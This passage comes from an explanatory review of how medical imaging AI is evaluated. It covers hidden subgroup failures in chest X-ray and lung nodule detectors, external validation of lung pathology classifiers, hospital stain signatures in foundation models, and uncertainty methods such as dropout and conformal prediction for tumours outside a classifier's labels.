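A patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening, so a detector is most useful for patients without a drain. But 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test set had one, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who no longer needed the diagnosis.

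The model may have learned to use the drain as a sign of collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the gap may also be partly due to small untreated collapses being hard to see, since radiologists often miss them too. The results do not show how much each factor matters.

Clustering also found the drain problem. The team applied k-means, a simple clustering method, to the model's internal features and compared a cluster with a high error rate to one with a low error rate. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so a radiologist comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference.

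The same method failed on MURA. Degenerative joint disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster, while metal implants made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster. These differences would have been too small to lead a reviewer to either subgroup, even though the model's AUC differed greatly between the two subgroups.

### A commercial system without the drain problem

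Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial chest X-ray system, for the same weakness. Its maker's radiology products are now sold under the name Harrison.ai. The developers had trained the system to detect 124 findings, including chest drains.

Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 X-ray examinations. The researchers then measured the AUC for simple pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and tension pneumothorax separately in four subgroups, making eight comparisons in all: patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. Tension pneumothorax is the dangerous form, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. A subgroup passed if the confidence interval ruled out an AUC more than 0.05 below the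 overall figure.

All eight passed. For simple collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. The lowest AUC was 0.968, in patients who were not upright.

Seah and colleagues suggest that detailed training labels protected the system, since a model trained to recognise a drain as a separate finding is less likely to mistake it for a collapsed lung. Of the four characteristics, only the patient's position had no training label, and it was associated with the largest drop. They call this circumstantial evidence, because a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

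The result shows that a system can perform well on untreated collapsed lungs, but the test was limited. Only 65 of the simple collapsed lungs had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The researchers also compared each subgroup with the whole test set, which includes that subgroup, so any gap looks smaller than it would if they had directly compared patients with and without drains. They measured AUC rather than sensitivity at the threshold in use, the measure on which the hip-fracture model had been weak.

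Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of its 11 authors were employees of the company or on secondment to it. Luke Oakden-Rayner, the first author of the 2020 study, was also an author and declared no competing interests.

### Lung nodule detectors by type of nodule

On CT, a solid nodule hides the blood vessels behind it. A ground-glass (non-solid) nodule is a hazy patch through which the vessels remain visible, and it contrasts much less with the surrounding lung. It can be an early adenocarcinoma or a precursor of one.

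*Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on 150 patients from two Chinese centres, using one nodule per patient. Three radiologists agreed on the nodules the detectors should have found. One detector missed 19 of the 150 nodules and the other missed 22, for overall sensitivities of 87% and 85%. Each missed 17 of the 46 ground-glass nodules.

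The Dutch study *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2023) trained a detector and tested it on 200 routine CT scans from two hospitals. A panel of five radiologists provided the reference answers. At an average of one false alarm per scan, the detector missed 52 of 622 nodules.

| Detector | Ground-glass nodules missed | Other nodules missed |
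|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, vendor A | 17 of 46 (37%) | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| Liang and colleagues, vendor B | 17 of 46 (37%) | 5 of 104 (5%) |
| Hendrix and colleagues, both hospitals | 6 of 18 (33%) | 46 of 604 (8%) |

Hendrix and colleagues say the detector probably missed some ground-glass nodules because such nodules have low contrast and made up only about 10% of the training set. The detector also missed three of the 59 primary lung cancers, two of them non-solid and one next to the lining of the lung. At least three of the five radiologists found each of the 59, although no single radiologist found them all. The detector and the radiologists had different weaknesses, since the detector found 62 of the 82 metastases that most of the radiologists had missed.

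Liang and colleagues also measured the density of the missed ground-glass nodules, which averaged about −730 Hounsfield units (HU), on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. They describe this as a "blind spot" and a threshold below which detection fails. Their data do not establish a threshold, because they measured only the missed nodules, and calculating a miss rate at a given density requires measuring the detected ones too. Each detector found 29 ground-glass nodules, and if those also averaged −730 HU, density would not explain the misses.

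The study also does not show how much harm the misses would cause. Many of the study's nodules had no tissue diagnosis. The researchers cite evidence that up to 34% of persistent ground-glass nodules are malignant, compared with 7% of solid ones. They also say that ground-glass nodules of 5 mm or less often hardly grow, and that finding them can lead to needless worry, scans and surgery. One detector's version number appears to contain a date in 2019, so the results may not apply to newer software.

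Some detectors have the opposite weakness and miss solid masses. In *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of multiple primary lung cancer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019), surgeons in Beijing ran a program designed for ground-glass and partly solid nodules on scans from 53 patients and compared its output with 108 lesions they had removed. The program missed 19. They report that it could not recognise solid masses or central tumours of 2 cm or more, but the paper gives inconsistent counts of how many of the 19 were solid. Nine of the missed lesions were benign, six were invasive adenocarcinomas and two were metastases.

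A radiologist would probably notice a large mass without help, so an AI's failure to detect one is most dangerous if nobody reads the scan closely. It is also easy to leave large masses out of a test. Hendrix and colleagues excluded masses over 30 mm, as nodule studies usually do, so their results don't cover large tumours.

These audits provide little information about rare cancers. Liang et al. and Hendrix et al. sorted the nodules by their appearance on CT, but several tumour types can look the same. Li et al. had tissue diagnoses, but more than three quarters of their lesions were adenocarcinomas or precursors of adenocarcinoma. Only one was a squamous cell carcinoma, and they list no large-cell neuroendocrine carcinomas or carcinoids.

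### Automatic subgroup discovery

Later researchers have developed the clustering approach further. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, describe a method called GEORGE, which looks for subgroups and then tries to improve the model's performance on them:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad labels, such as "benign" and "malignant".
2. Take the features that the classifier calculates for each image just before its final answer, and cluster the images within each class.
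3. Train a new classifier to minimise the average loss on whichever cluster currently has the highest loss.

The second step should find weak subgroups because a classifier's answer depends only on its features. If two subtypes of the same class had identical distributions of features, the classifier would perform equally well on both. A gap in performance therefore means that the features differ, and a larger gap requires a larger difference. The subtypes may still overlap too much to form separate clusters. Sohoni and colleagues also found that standard clustering methods often missed small groups even when these were well separated, so GEORGE first divides the data into more clusters than seem necessary and then discards those that look spurious.

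On a public collection of skin-lesion images, the ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.957. Almost half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The AUC fell to 0.922 without those images, and to 0.875 when the benign images were limited to biopsied lesions. GEORGE detected the patch without being given a label for it. In 70% of runs, it also produced a cluster mainly of those biopsied lesions, which doctors had found hard to diagnose.

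Retraining did not help with these images. The AUC for biopsied lesions was 0.876 afterwards, while the overall AUC fell to 0.927. Retraining with the true subgroup labels gave an AUC of 0.875 for biopsied lesions, so inaccurate clusters were not the obstacle. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subgroups that a model neglects because they are small from subgroups that are hard to classify because they resemble another class. Reweighting the groups in training can help with the first kind but cannot add information that the images lack. On bird photographs, where the difficulty was an imbalance between groups, the same procedure raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 63% to 76%.

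In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (MICCAI conference on medical imaging, 2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used subgroup discovery only to measure performance. They combined features from CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, with the predictions of the classifier under test, and used the result to divide the images into 15 groups. To check the method, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and treated one as unknown. The discovered groups reflected the performance gaps that the unknown mark had caused.

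They then applied it to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on unaltered chest X-rays. The classifier's accuracy was around 90% on most of the groups the method found, but below 60% on some. Grouping the X-rays by recorded information such as age, sex and other conditions gave a narrower range of accuracy and did not reveal the low-accuracy groups. In a skin-lesion collection, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was 5%.

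In the skin result, 5% accuracy means the classifier must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant, so almost all the errors were false alarms. The method groups images partly by the classifier's own predictions. If it collects images that the classifier called malignant, and malignant lesions are rare, the group will have low accuracy even if the images have nothing else in common. The result can't be checked against a correct list of hidden subgroups, because none exists for real images.

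Bissoto and colleagues can form groups without diagnostic labels, but someone must still supply the correct diagnoses to calculate accuracy. An expert then has to look at the images in each group where the model performs poorly to find out what they share, which is how Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) identified the biopsied lesions in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*. The expert also has to judge whether the shared feature matters to patients. A new set of cases labelled for that feature can then show whether the model really performs worse on them.

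Rare tumours are difficult for these methods because they may not form their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues ran GEORGE on handwritten digits after removing most of the eights, so that eights made up only 1.2% of their class. In 80% of runs, one cluster contained at least 74% of the eights, but up to 46% of that cluster could be other digits. The k-means method that revealed the drain problem considered only clusters of more than 100 images. A test set would need more than 17,000 lung cancers to include 100 LCNECs if LCNEC were as common in it as in the US registry.

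## Tests in other hospitals and on other scanners

A model may perform well on every subtype at the hospital that supplied its training data and still fail at another. External validation tests for this by running the finished model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. Scanners, stains and patients differ between hospitals, so the test mostly measures the effect of covariate shift, though disease rates often differ too. It usually doesn't involve semantic shift, because researchers tend to collect outside cases only of diseases that the model already has labels for.

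### Lung pathology models

Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, searched for work published between January 2010 and October 2024. They found 239 papers on models that diagnose lung cancer from tissue slides, but only about a tenth of these papers described an external test. Their review covers 22 studies.

Sixteen of the 22 models identified the tumour type. Thirteen of those distinguished adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, and the other three also identified small cell carcinoma. None had a label for LCNEC, carcinoid or any other rare lung cancer. Average AUCs for this task ranged from 0.746 to 0.999.

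The test sets ranged from 20 to 2,115 samples. Arun and colleagues judged 86% of the studies to be at high risk of bias in their design or choice of participants, and 50% in their choice of images. Ten studies used a retrospective case-control design, in which researchers collect known cancers and known non-cancers separately. Such collections tend to leave out early or borderline cases, so a model can perform better on them than it would on ordinary patients. The reviewers found no completed prospective cohort study or randomised trial.

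About 90% of the studies did not report the mix of subtypes and stages in their data. Seventeen reported an AUC, but only four reported sensitivity or specificity. Most of these papers therefore do not show whether the test data included any rare tumours, or how many cancers the model missed at a usable threshold.

### A classifier tested on six outside collections

Kludt, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Next-generation lung cancer pathology*, ran a much larger test than most. They trained a classifier on about 1,060 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection whose lung slides came from 36 institutes. The classifier finds the tumour on a slide, marks the parts that look like adenocarcinoma and those that look squamous, and uses the area of each to decide the subtype.

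The team tested it on 3,787 slides of surgical specimens from 1,384 patients. Five of the six collections came from hospitals in Germany, Austria and Japan, and the sixth was a public US collection. Five kinds of scanner produced the slide images. Accuracy ranged from 92.9% to 97.8%. On 310 biopsy slides from two hospitals, it was 94.1% and 95.5%, although the team had excluded loose-cell samples and badly fragmented tissue.

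Nearly all the errors on surgical slides were on poorly differentiated solid tumours, whose cells have few of the features that distinguish the two types. Kludt and colleagues gave five expert pathologists a set of slides on which the classifier had struggled, most of which it had misclassified. Using only the standard stain, the pathologists correctly identified the type in 37–73% of the surgical slides and 42–75% of the biopsies. Because of how the slides were chosen, these figures cannot be used to compare the pathologists' overall accuracy with the classifier's. The results do show that the standard stain is often not enough for such tumours, and that a pathologist would need protein stains to settle the diagnosis.

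The result is good evidence that the classifier can distinguish two common cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in unfamiliar laboratories. It doesn't show how the classifier would handle a third tumour type, because every test slide showed one of these two cancers and the classifier could give only those two diagnoses. Even if the collections had included LCNECs in the same proportion as the US registry and the classifier had mislabelled all of them, accuracy would have fallen by much less than the gap of almost five points between the six collections.

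### How a model can recognise the hospital

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and the differences are visible in the digital image. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also lists surgical technique as a cause of these differences, so correcting the colours may not remove all the differences between hospitals' images.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly these traces affect foundation models. They took 2,000 small image patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and ran ten foundation models on them. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, called its nearest neighbours. They then calculated a robustness index:

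robustness index = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches, and one neighbour can count in both. If patches had on average 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75. A higher index means cancer type more strongly affects which patches the model treats as similar, relative to the centre.

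Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier trained on the foundation models' features identified the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69–83%.

Even meaningless features would score about 1 in this collection, because two patches chosen at random are as likely to share a cancer type as a medical centre. The index compares the influence of cancer type and medical centre on the features, and does not measure how accurate a diagnosis based on those features would be.

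Differences in staining between hospitals can cause a misdiagnosis. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among the training patches closest to it. If a model groups patches by stain, a breast cancer patch may lie closer to colon cancer patches from its own hospital than to breast cancer patches from elsewhere. The classifier then labels it colon cancer. De Jong and colleagues call the misleading neighbours "same-center confounders".

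To see how often this happened, they examined errors on breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the wrongly labelled neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was more than 95% among the closest neighbours. Logistic regression, which can give less weight to features that reflect the centre, was also more likely to misclassify patches that had been misclassified in this way. Some of that overlap may be because certain patches are hard for any method.

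Models could be especially likely to rely on differences between hospitals when identifying rare tumours, because specialist centres collect many of these cases. If all the NUT carcinomas in a training set came from one such centre and the common cancers came from elsewhere, a model could identify NUT carcinoma by the centre's stain. Testing it on more slides from the same sources would not reveal the problem. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* reports a general form of this effect in ten foundation models. Tests overestimated performance on new sources when the training and test data came from the same mix of sources.

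### Larger tests of hospital signatures

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues followed up this work with PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches in 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The team tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. The hospital a patch came from could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

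Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models trained on both images and text. Correcting the images or features afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Aignostics, a company that helped develop the PathoROB benchmark, uses scores from it to promote its own foundation model.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. The scale appears to differ from that of the earlier index, so the two sets of scores should not be compared. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training raised the index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, and many ended near 0.9.

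A model can be accurate even when its features carry a strong signature of where an image came from. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient at the same institution. The slide a patch came from could be predicted from the models' features with 81–90% accuracy, against 11% by chance. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature and was also the most accurate at grading tissue on a slide it had not seen, at 60%. Virchow2 had one of the weakest signatures but only 47% accuracy. Nine slides are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result shows why a robustness score cannot replace a test of diagnostic accuracy.

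### Stains and scanners in a study of rare tumours

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*. They studied 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, including sarcomas and growths that resemble them. Sarcomas make up less than 2% of all cancers, but in this study each tumour type had its own label and about 100 slides in the main collection.

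The team trained classifiers using six foundation models and ResNet50, an older kind of network. All the training slides came from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England. The team then tested the classifiers on 280 other slides from that hospital and 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions. The table shows the average accuracy across the 14 types and the spread between types in percentage points.

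| Model | Slides stained at the training hospital | Slides stained at many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% ± 7.0 | 86.9% ± 8.6 |
| Virchow | 92.1% ± 6.7 | 85.9% ± 15.2 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% ± 6.3 | 84.2% ± 18.9 |
| PRISM | 88.2% ± 9.3 | 81.1% ± 14.0 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% ± 6.6 | 73.7% ± 23.3 |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% ± 6.6 | 73.6% ± 15.7 |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% ± 9.1 | 46.6% ± 30.6 |

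The best foundation models lost roughly 6–10 points, far less than ResNet50. With UNI-v2, however, the spread in accuracy between tumour types tripled. Accuracy held up for synovial sarcoma and two other types, but was lowest for two benign growths, nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma.

The outside slides also came from different patients, so staining may not explain the whole loss. Other hospitals often refer difficult cases to a specialist centre, which could have made the outside set harder. But the training hospital had stained some of the outside slides, which would have made the set easier.

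Adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Google Path Foundation and ResNet50, but not TITAN, Virchow or PRISM. Results for nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma also improved.

To study scanners separately from staining, Chai and colleagues scanned the same training slides on three machines and trained a classifier on each set of scans. They tested all the classifiers on slides scanned on one of the machines. TITAN and UNI-v2 performed consistently, while Virchow, CONCH-v1.5 and PRISM lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed, even though Virchow had been among the best models on slides stained elsewhere.

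The team also cut thin sections from one tumour of each type and sent them to 30 hospital laboratories for staining. In plots of the features from UNI-v2 and TITAN, the sections grouped by tumour type rather than by laboratory. Each type came from a single patient, so the models may have grouped the sections by patient, much as Ebbert and Della Corte's models could recognise individual slides. The result is therefore only weak evidence against de Jong and colleagues' finding.

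*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* describes 306 classifiers that detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in a tumour. Classifiers with a higher AUC on the original slides were not reliably more robust under four simulated staining conditions.

### Nodule detectors on thick CT slices

CT settings can affect scan detectors in a similar way. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite a comparison in which two commercial detectors found fewer nodules than radiologists and raised more false alarms. The scans in that comparison had 5 mm slices. Slices this thick blend a small nodule with the lung around it, which makes the nodule fainter.

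Bertolaccini and colleagues think the results suggest that detectors that perform well on carefully selected thin-slice scans may perform worse on routine ones. They don't treat the results as proof that radiologists are better in general. To isolate the effect of slice thickness, researchers would need to run the detectors on thick and thin images of the same patients.

### When the best model on average does worse on many patients

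Hospitals often choose between models by comparing average accuracy. Researchers have repeatedly found that models more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on data from a new source, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups of images on which this pattern reverses.

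In their chest X-ray experiment, the MIT team trained 1,800 models to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the outside test images from a fifth. The procedure had three steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training collections.
2. Record which of the 71,433 outside images each model classified correctly.
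3. Search for a large subset of the outside images on which the models with higher accuracy in step 1 tend to have lower accuracy.

The two accuracies were strongly correlated (0.86) across all the outside images, but negatively correlated (−0.60) in a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. The team found similar reversals in a cancer pathology collection, in about a quarter of the images from one outside hospital and about 40% of those from another.

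Marzyeh Ghassemi, a member of the team, based a widely quoted claim on these results. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, she told Jarvis that the model that performed best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the data in a new setting. The 75% comes from the chest X-rays, but the 6% comes from a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects, so it is not a lower limit for medicine.

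The claim also goes further than the correlations support. A negative correlation means that models with higher average accuracy tended to do worse on the subset, but the model with the highest average need not have been the worst there. It also doesn't show how much worse they did. Suppose model A is right on 80% of the subset and 60% of the other images, while model B is right on 79% of the subset and 80% of the others. If the subset contains 77% of the images, B's overall accuracy is 79.2% and A's is 75.4%, so most hospitals would sensibly choose B even though it is slightly worse for more than three quarters of patients.

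The team searched for subsets with this property, so chance could have produced some of the effect. To guard against this, they chose each subset using one group of models and checked it with others. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so difficult images alone do not explain the reversal. Because the check used new models on the same images, it does not show that the pattern would recur in new patients.

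The chest X-ray subset had some clinical meaning, because models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital comparing two models could test both separately on conditions like these, using its own scans.

### Common and rare types in outside tests

External validation works well for familiar diseases because outside hospitals can supply enough cases. Kludt and colleagues had 2,521 slides of adenocarcinoma and 1,266 of squamous cell carcinoma, enough to compare performance between hospitals. A new hospital still needs to run its own test, since its stain or scanner may differ from those already tested. It also needs to monitor the model after installation, because its equipment may later change.

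The largest test set in the review by Arun and colleagues had 2,115 samples. If large-cell neuroendocrine carcinoma (LCNEC), a rare subtype, were as common in that set as in the US registry, the set would contain only about 12 cases, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Arun and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of samples and the results for each subtype, and explain why any subtypes are missing.

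Researchers can pool rare cases from many hospitals, but if each hospital contributes only one or two, they cannot easily tell whether a model failed because of the tumour or the stain. Chai and colleagues' method of sending sections of one tumour to 30 laboratories could help. If a classifier recognised an LCNEC on some laboratories' sections but not on others, the cause would probably be the staining, because the tumour was the same. Testers would still need tumours from many patients to measure how well the classifier recognises LCNEC in general.

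## Classifiers shown tumours they have no label for

Pathology laboratories receive every kind of lung tumour, but most lung slide classifiers have labels for only two or three. A few teams have tested classifiers on tumours outside those labels, and others have added an option to withhold a diagnosis.

### The cancers on the label lists

In *Deep learning-based six-type classifier for lung cancer and mimics*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) aimed to cover a wider range of lung disease than earlier classifiers. Their six labels are three cancers (adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and small cell carcinoma), tuberculosis, organising pneumonia (an inflammation that doctors can mistake for a tumour) and normal lung. None of the six earlier lung classifiers they list has a label for a lung cancer other than these three, though two divide adenocarcinoma into subtypes.

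The lists of labels have grown little since. *CARE* (2026), which introduces a pathology foundation model, uses one lung benchmark with the same three cancers and another with only two labels. However, Ilié and colleagues' classifier has a label for LCNEC, and *Automated classification of lung cancer subtypes cells using microscopic images* mentions a 2022 classifier that also has one.

Yang and colleagues' classifier had AUCs of 0.918 to 0.978 on four test collections totalling 1,067 slides. Its development set included only slides with typical signs of one of the six diagnoses. To avoid missing a cancer, the researchers made the software label a tile as cancer if any of the three cancers had a probability above 10%, unless the probability of normal lung was above 90%. This rule might well lead the software to diagnose a large cell neuroendocrine carcinoma (LCNEC) as cancer, but it would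 name the wrong type because LCNEC is not one of the six diagnoses.

### Measuring uncertainty with dropout

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, trained a classifier with two labels, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, that can abstain. They used 941 slides from the public TCGA collection, divided almost equally between the two cancers. The method has five steps:

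1. **Score each tile 30 times.** A neural network calculates its answer through many small units. On each pass, the software switches off about a tenth of the units in the network's last two hidden layers at random, a technique called dropout, so the 30 answers differ.
2. **Measure the spread.** The average of the 30 answers is the prediction for the tile, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.
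3. **Set a threshold for tiles.** The team chose the threshold that best separated wrong predictions from right ones. It maximises the share of wrong predictions above the threshold plus the share of right predictions below it.
4. **Calculate the slide's uncertainty.** The software discards tiles above the threshold and averages the uncertainty of the rest.
5. **Set a threshold for slides.** The team chose this in the same way, and the classifier abstains on any slide above it.

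For example, a tile has low uncertainty if its probability of squamous carcinoma stays near 0.95 on every pass. If the probability swings between 0.2 and 0.9, the prediction depends heavily on which units are active.

Dolezal and colleagues set both thresholds using only training data, by repeatedly holding back part of it. Earlier researchers had often chosen a threshold after seeing the uncertainties of their test slides, which a hospital cannot do for future patients.

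On slides from 416 patients in an outside collection, an ordinary version of the classifier was 85.3% accurate. The version with dropout was 97.5% accurate on the patients for whom it gave a confident answer. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, the figures were 94.1% and 100%. Roughly a quarter of predictions were not confident, and leaving these harder cases to a pathologist improves the classifier's accuracy. The team had removed adenosquamous carcinomas, which contain both cancers, from all the collections.

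The method also needs enough examples of each label. At a ratio of three slides of one cancer to one of the other, its confident answers were still more reliable than an ordinary classifier's once the training set had at least 200 slides. At ten to one, they were no more reliable. The largest ten-to-one training set had only 26 slides of the less common cancer, so the imbalance itself may not be the cause. A developer who added a label for LCNEC would probably have both few slides and a large imbalance.

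### 4,015 tumours with no correct label

Dolezal and colleagues then ran the classifier on 4,015 tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma. It marked 3,153 of them (78.5%) as low-confidence. It mislabelled the other 862 (21.5%) with high confidence, 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma.

All these tumours came from organs other than the lung. Pathologists usually know which organ a sample came from, so a laboratory could keep most such slides away from a lung classifier without measuring uncertainty. It could not use the organ to exclude an LCNEC or a NUT carcinoma taken from a lung. The experiment did not include rare lung cancers, and the classifier might abstain on fewer of them if they look more like the two cancers it was trained to recognise.

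Even at the measured rate, the problem would barely show in accuracy figures. Suppose a laboratory runs the classifier on 1,000 lung cancers, including 30 for which it has no label. If it answers confidently for three quarters of the other 970 and is right 97.5% of the time, about 709 of those answers are correct and 18 are wrong. It also confidently misnames about six of the 30 unlabelled tumours. Including these lowers the accuracy of its confident answers by less than one percentage point.

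A classifier can report low uncertainty for a kind of tumour it was not trained on. Dolezal and colleagues also tested 2,456 adenocarcinomas from other organs, including the breast and colon. The classifier made high-confidence predictions for 59% of them, and 95% of those predictions were "adenocarcinoma". The team counts this as a success because the label gives the right cell type. However, a breast cancer that had spread to the lung could receive the same high-confidence label, with no warning that it started elsewhere.

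Dropout is better suited to tumours that fall between two labels. In another experiment, the team used a generative model to create images halfway between adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma, and mixed them into the data with random labels. The classifiers were confident about at most 0.8% of these artificial slides, compared with 71–93% of real ones. But a tumour that resembles neither cancer may not fall between them. All 30 passes use the same trained network with some units missing, so if a NUT carcinoma has features that the network strongly associates with squamous carcinoma, every pass may give the same wrong answer.

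### Lung cancers withheld from training

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested lung cancers outside the known classes, which were again adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The team calls the cancers on the 115 withheld slides rare, but they include small cell carcinoma, which makes up about a tenth of all lung cancers.

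The detector ZIO compares a slide with a written description and one example slide of each known cancer, and treats the slide as unfamiliar if even the best match is poor. Its AUC for distinguishing the withheld cancers from the known ones was 0.87, compared with over 0.97 for two sets of non-cancerous lung slides. Five other detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.80 on the withheld cancers.

A detector with an AUC of 0.87 can still miss many tumours. Kahya and colleagues report only the AUC for the withheld lung cancers, but they give more detail for a test on breast cancers, where another version of ZIO also had an AUC of 0.87. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known lung cancers, that version also accepted 53% of the breast cancers.

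The lung result may also be too favourable. The known cancers came from TCGA and the withheld ones from a US screening trial, so differences in staining or scanning may have helped ZIO separate them. A fairer test would take both groups from the same laboratories. The study also measures only whether a detector would flag the tumours, not how many a classifier would confidently mislabel.

### Conformal prediction

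Conformal prediction lets a classifier return a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct label. This frequency is called coverage. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, describe the basic procedure. For 95% coverage, it works as follows:

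1. Run the finished classifier on *n* calibration cases, which have known diagnoses and played no part in training. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 999 cases, this is the 950th.
3. For each new case, include every label whose own score is no higher than that threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%.

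The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same population as the calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the method to a system that labels prostate biopsies as benign or cancerous. They tested it on 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including rare cancers and benign conditions that resemble cancer. Without conformal prediction, the system made 44 errors (25%). When the method was set to include the correct label 99.9% of the time, the system made three errors (2%) but returned both labels for 143 biopsies (80%), leaving them to a pathologist. It returned both labels for only 22% of ordinary biopsies.

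The system returned both labels, benign and cancer, for 106 of the 108 benign biopsies in the unusual set, and labelled the other two as cancer. Every biopsy in the set was either benign or cancerous, so the experiment tested unusual forms of known classes, not a disease the system had no label for.

A classifier with only two labels can abstain by returning both, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to its single-label answers on their own. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) points out that a system could reach 90% coverage by returning both labels for 90% of cases and a wrong single label for the other 10%. Real classifiers usually do much better, because their more confident predictions tend to be more accurate.

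### How 95% coverage can leave out a rare type

The basic guarantee is an average over all patients. In this invented example, a classifier has a label for LCNEC, which makes up 3% of cases:

| Tumour | Patients | Sets that include the correct type | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNEC | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Other lung cancers | 9,700 | 9,350 | 96.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The classifier meets its 95% coverage target overall, yet half the patients with LCNEC get a prediction set that omits LCNEC. It could still meet the target with zero coverage for LCNEC if coverage for the other cancers were 97.9%. The same is possible for any type that makes up less than 5% of cases.

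Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier for seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles, the most common class, and too low for the other six classes, including melanoma.

A change in the mix of patients can also push overall coverage below the guaranteed level. If LCNEC made up 20% of cases at a specialist centre and coverage for each group stayed the same, overall coverage would be 87%. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell below the target on tissue images from clinics that had supplied no training data. Recalibrating with 1,000 of those images restored coverage.

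### The cost of a guarantee for each type

Developers can guarantee coverage for each type by calibrating each label separately, using only cases of that type. For 95% coverage, this takes at least 19 cases per type. With 18, the position in step 2 is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The software then has to include the label in every patient's set, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the doctor no information.

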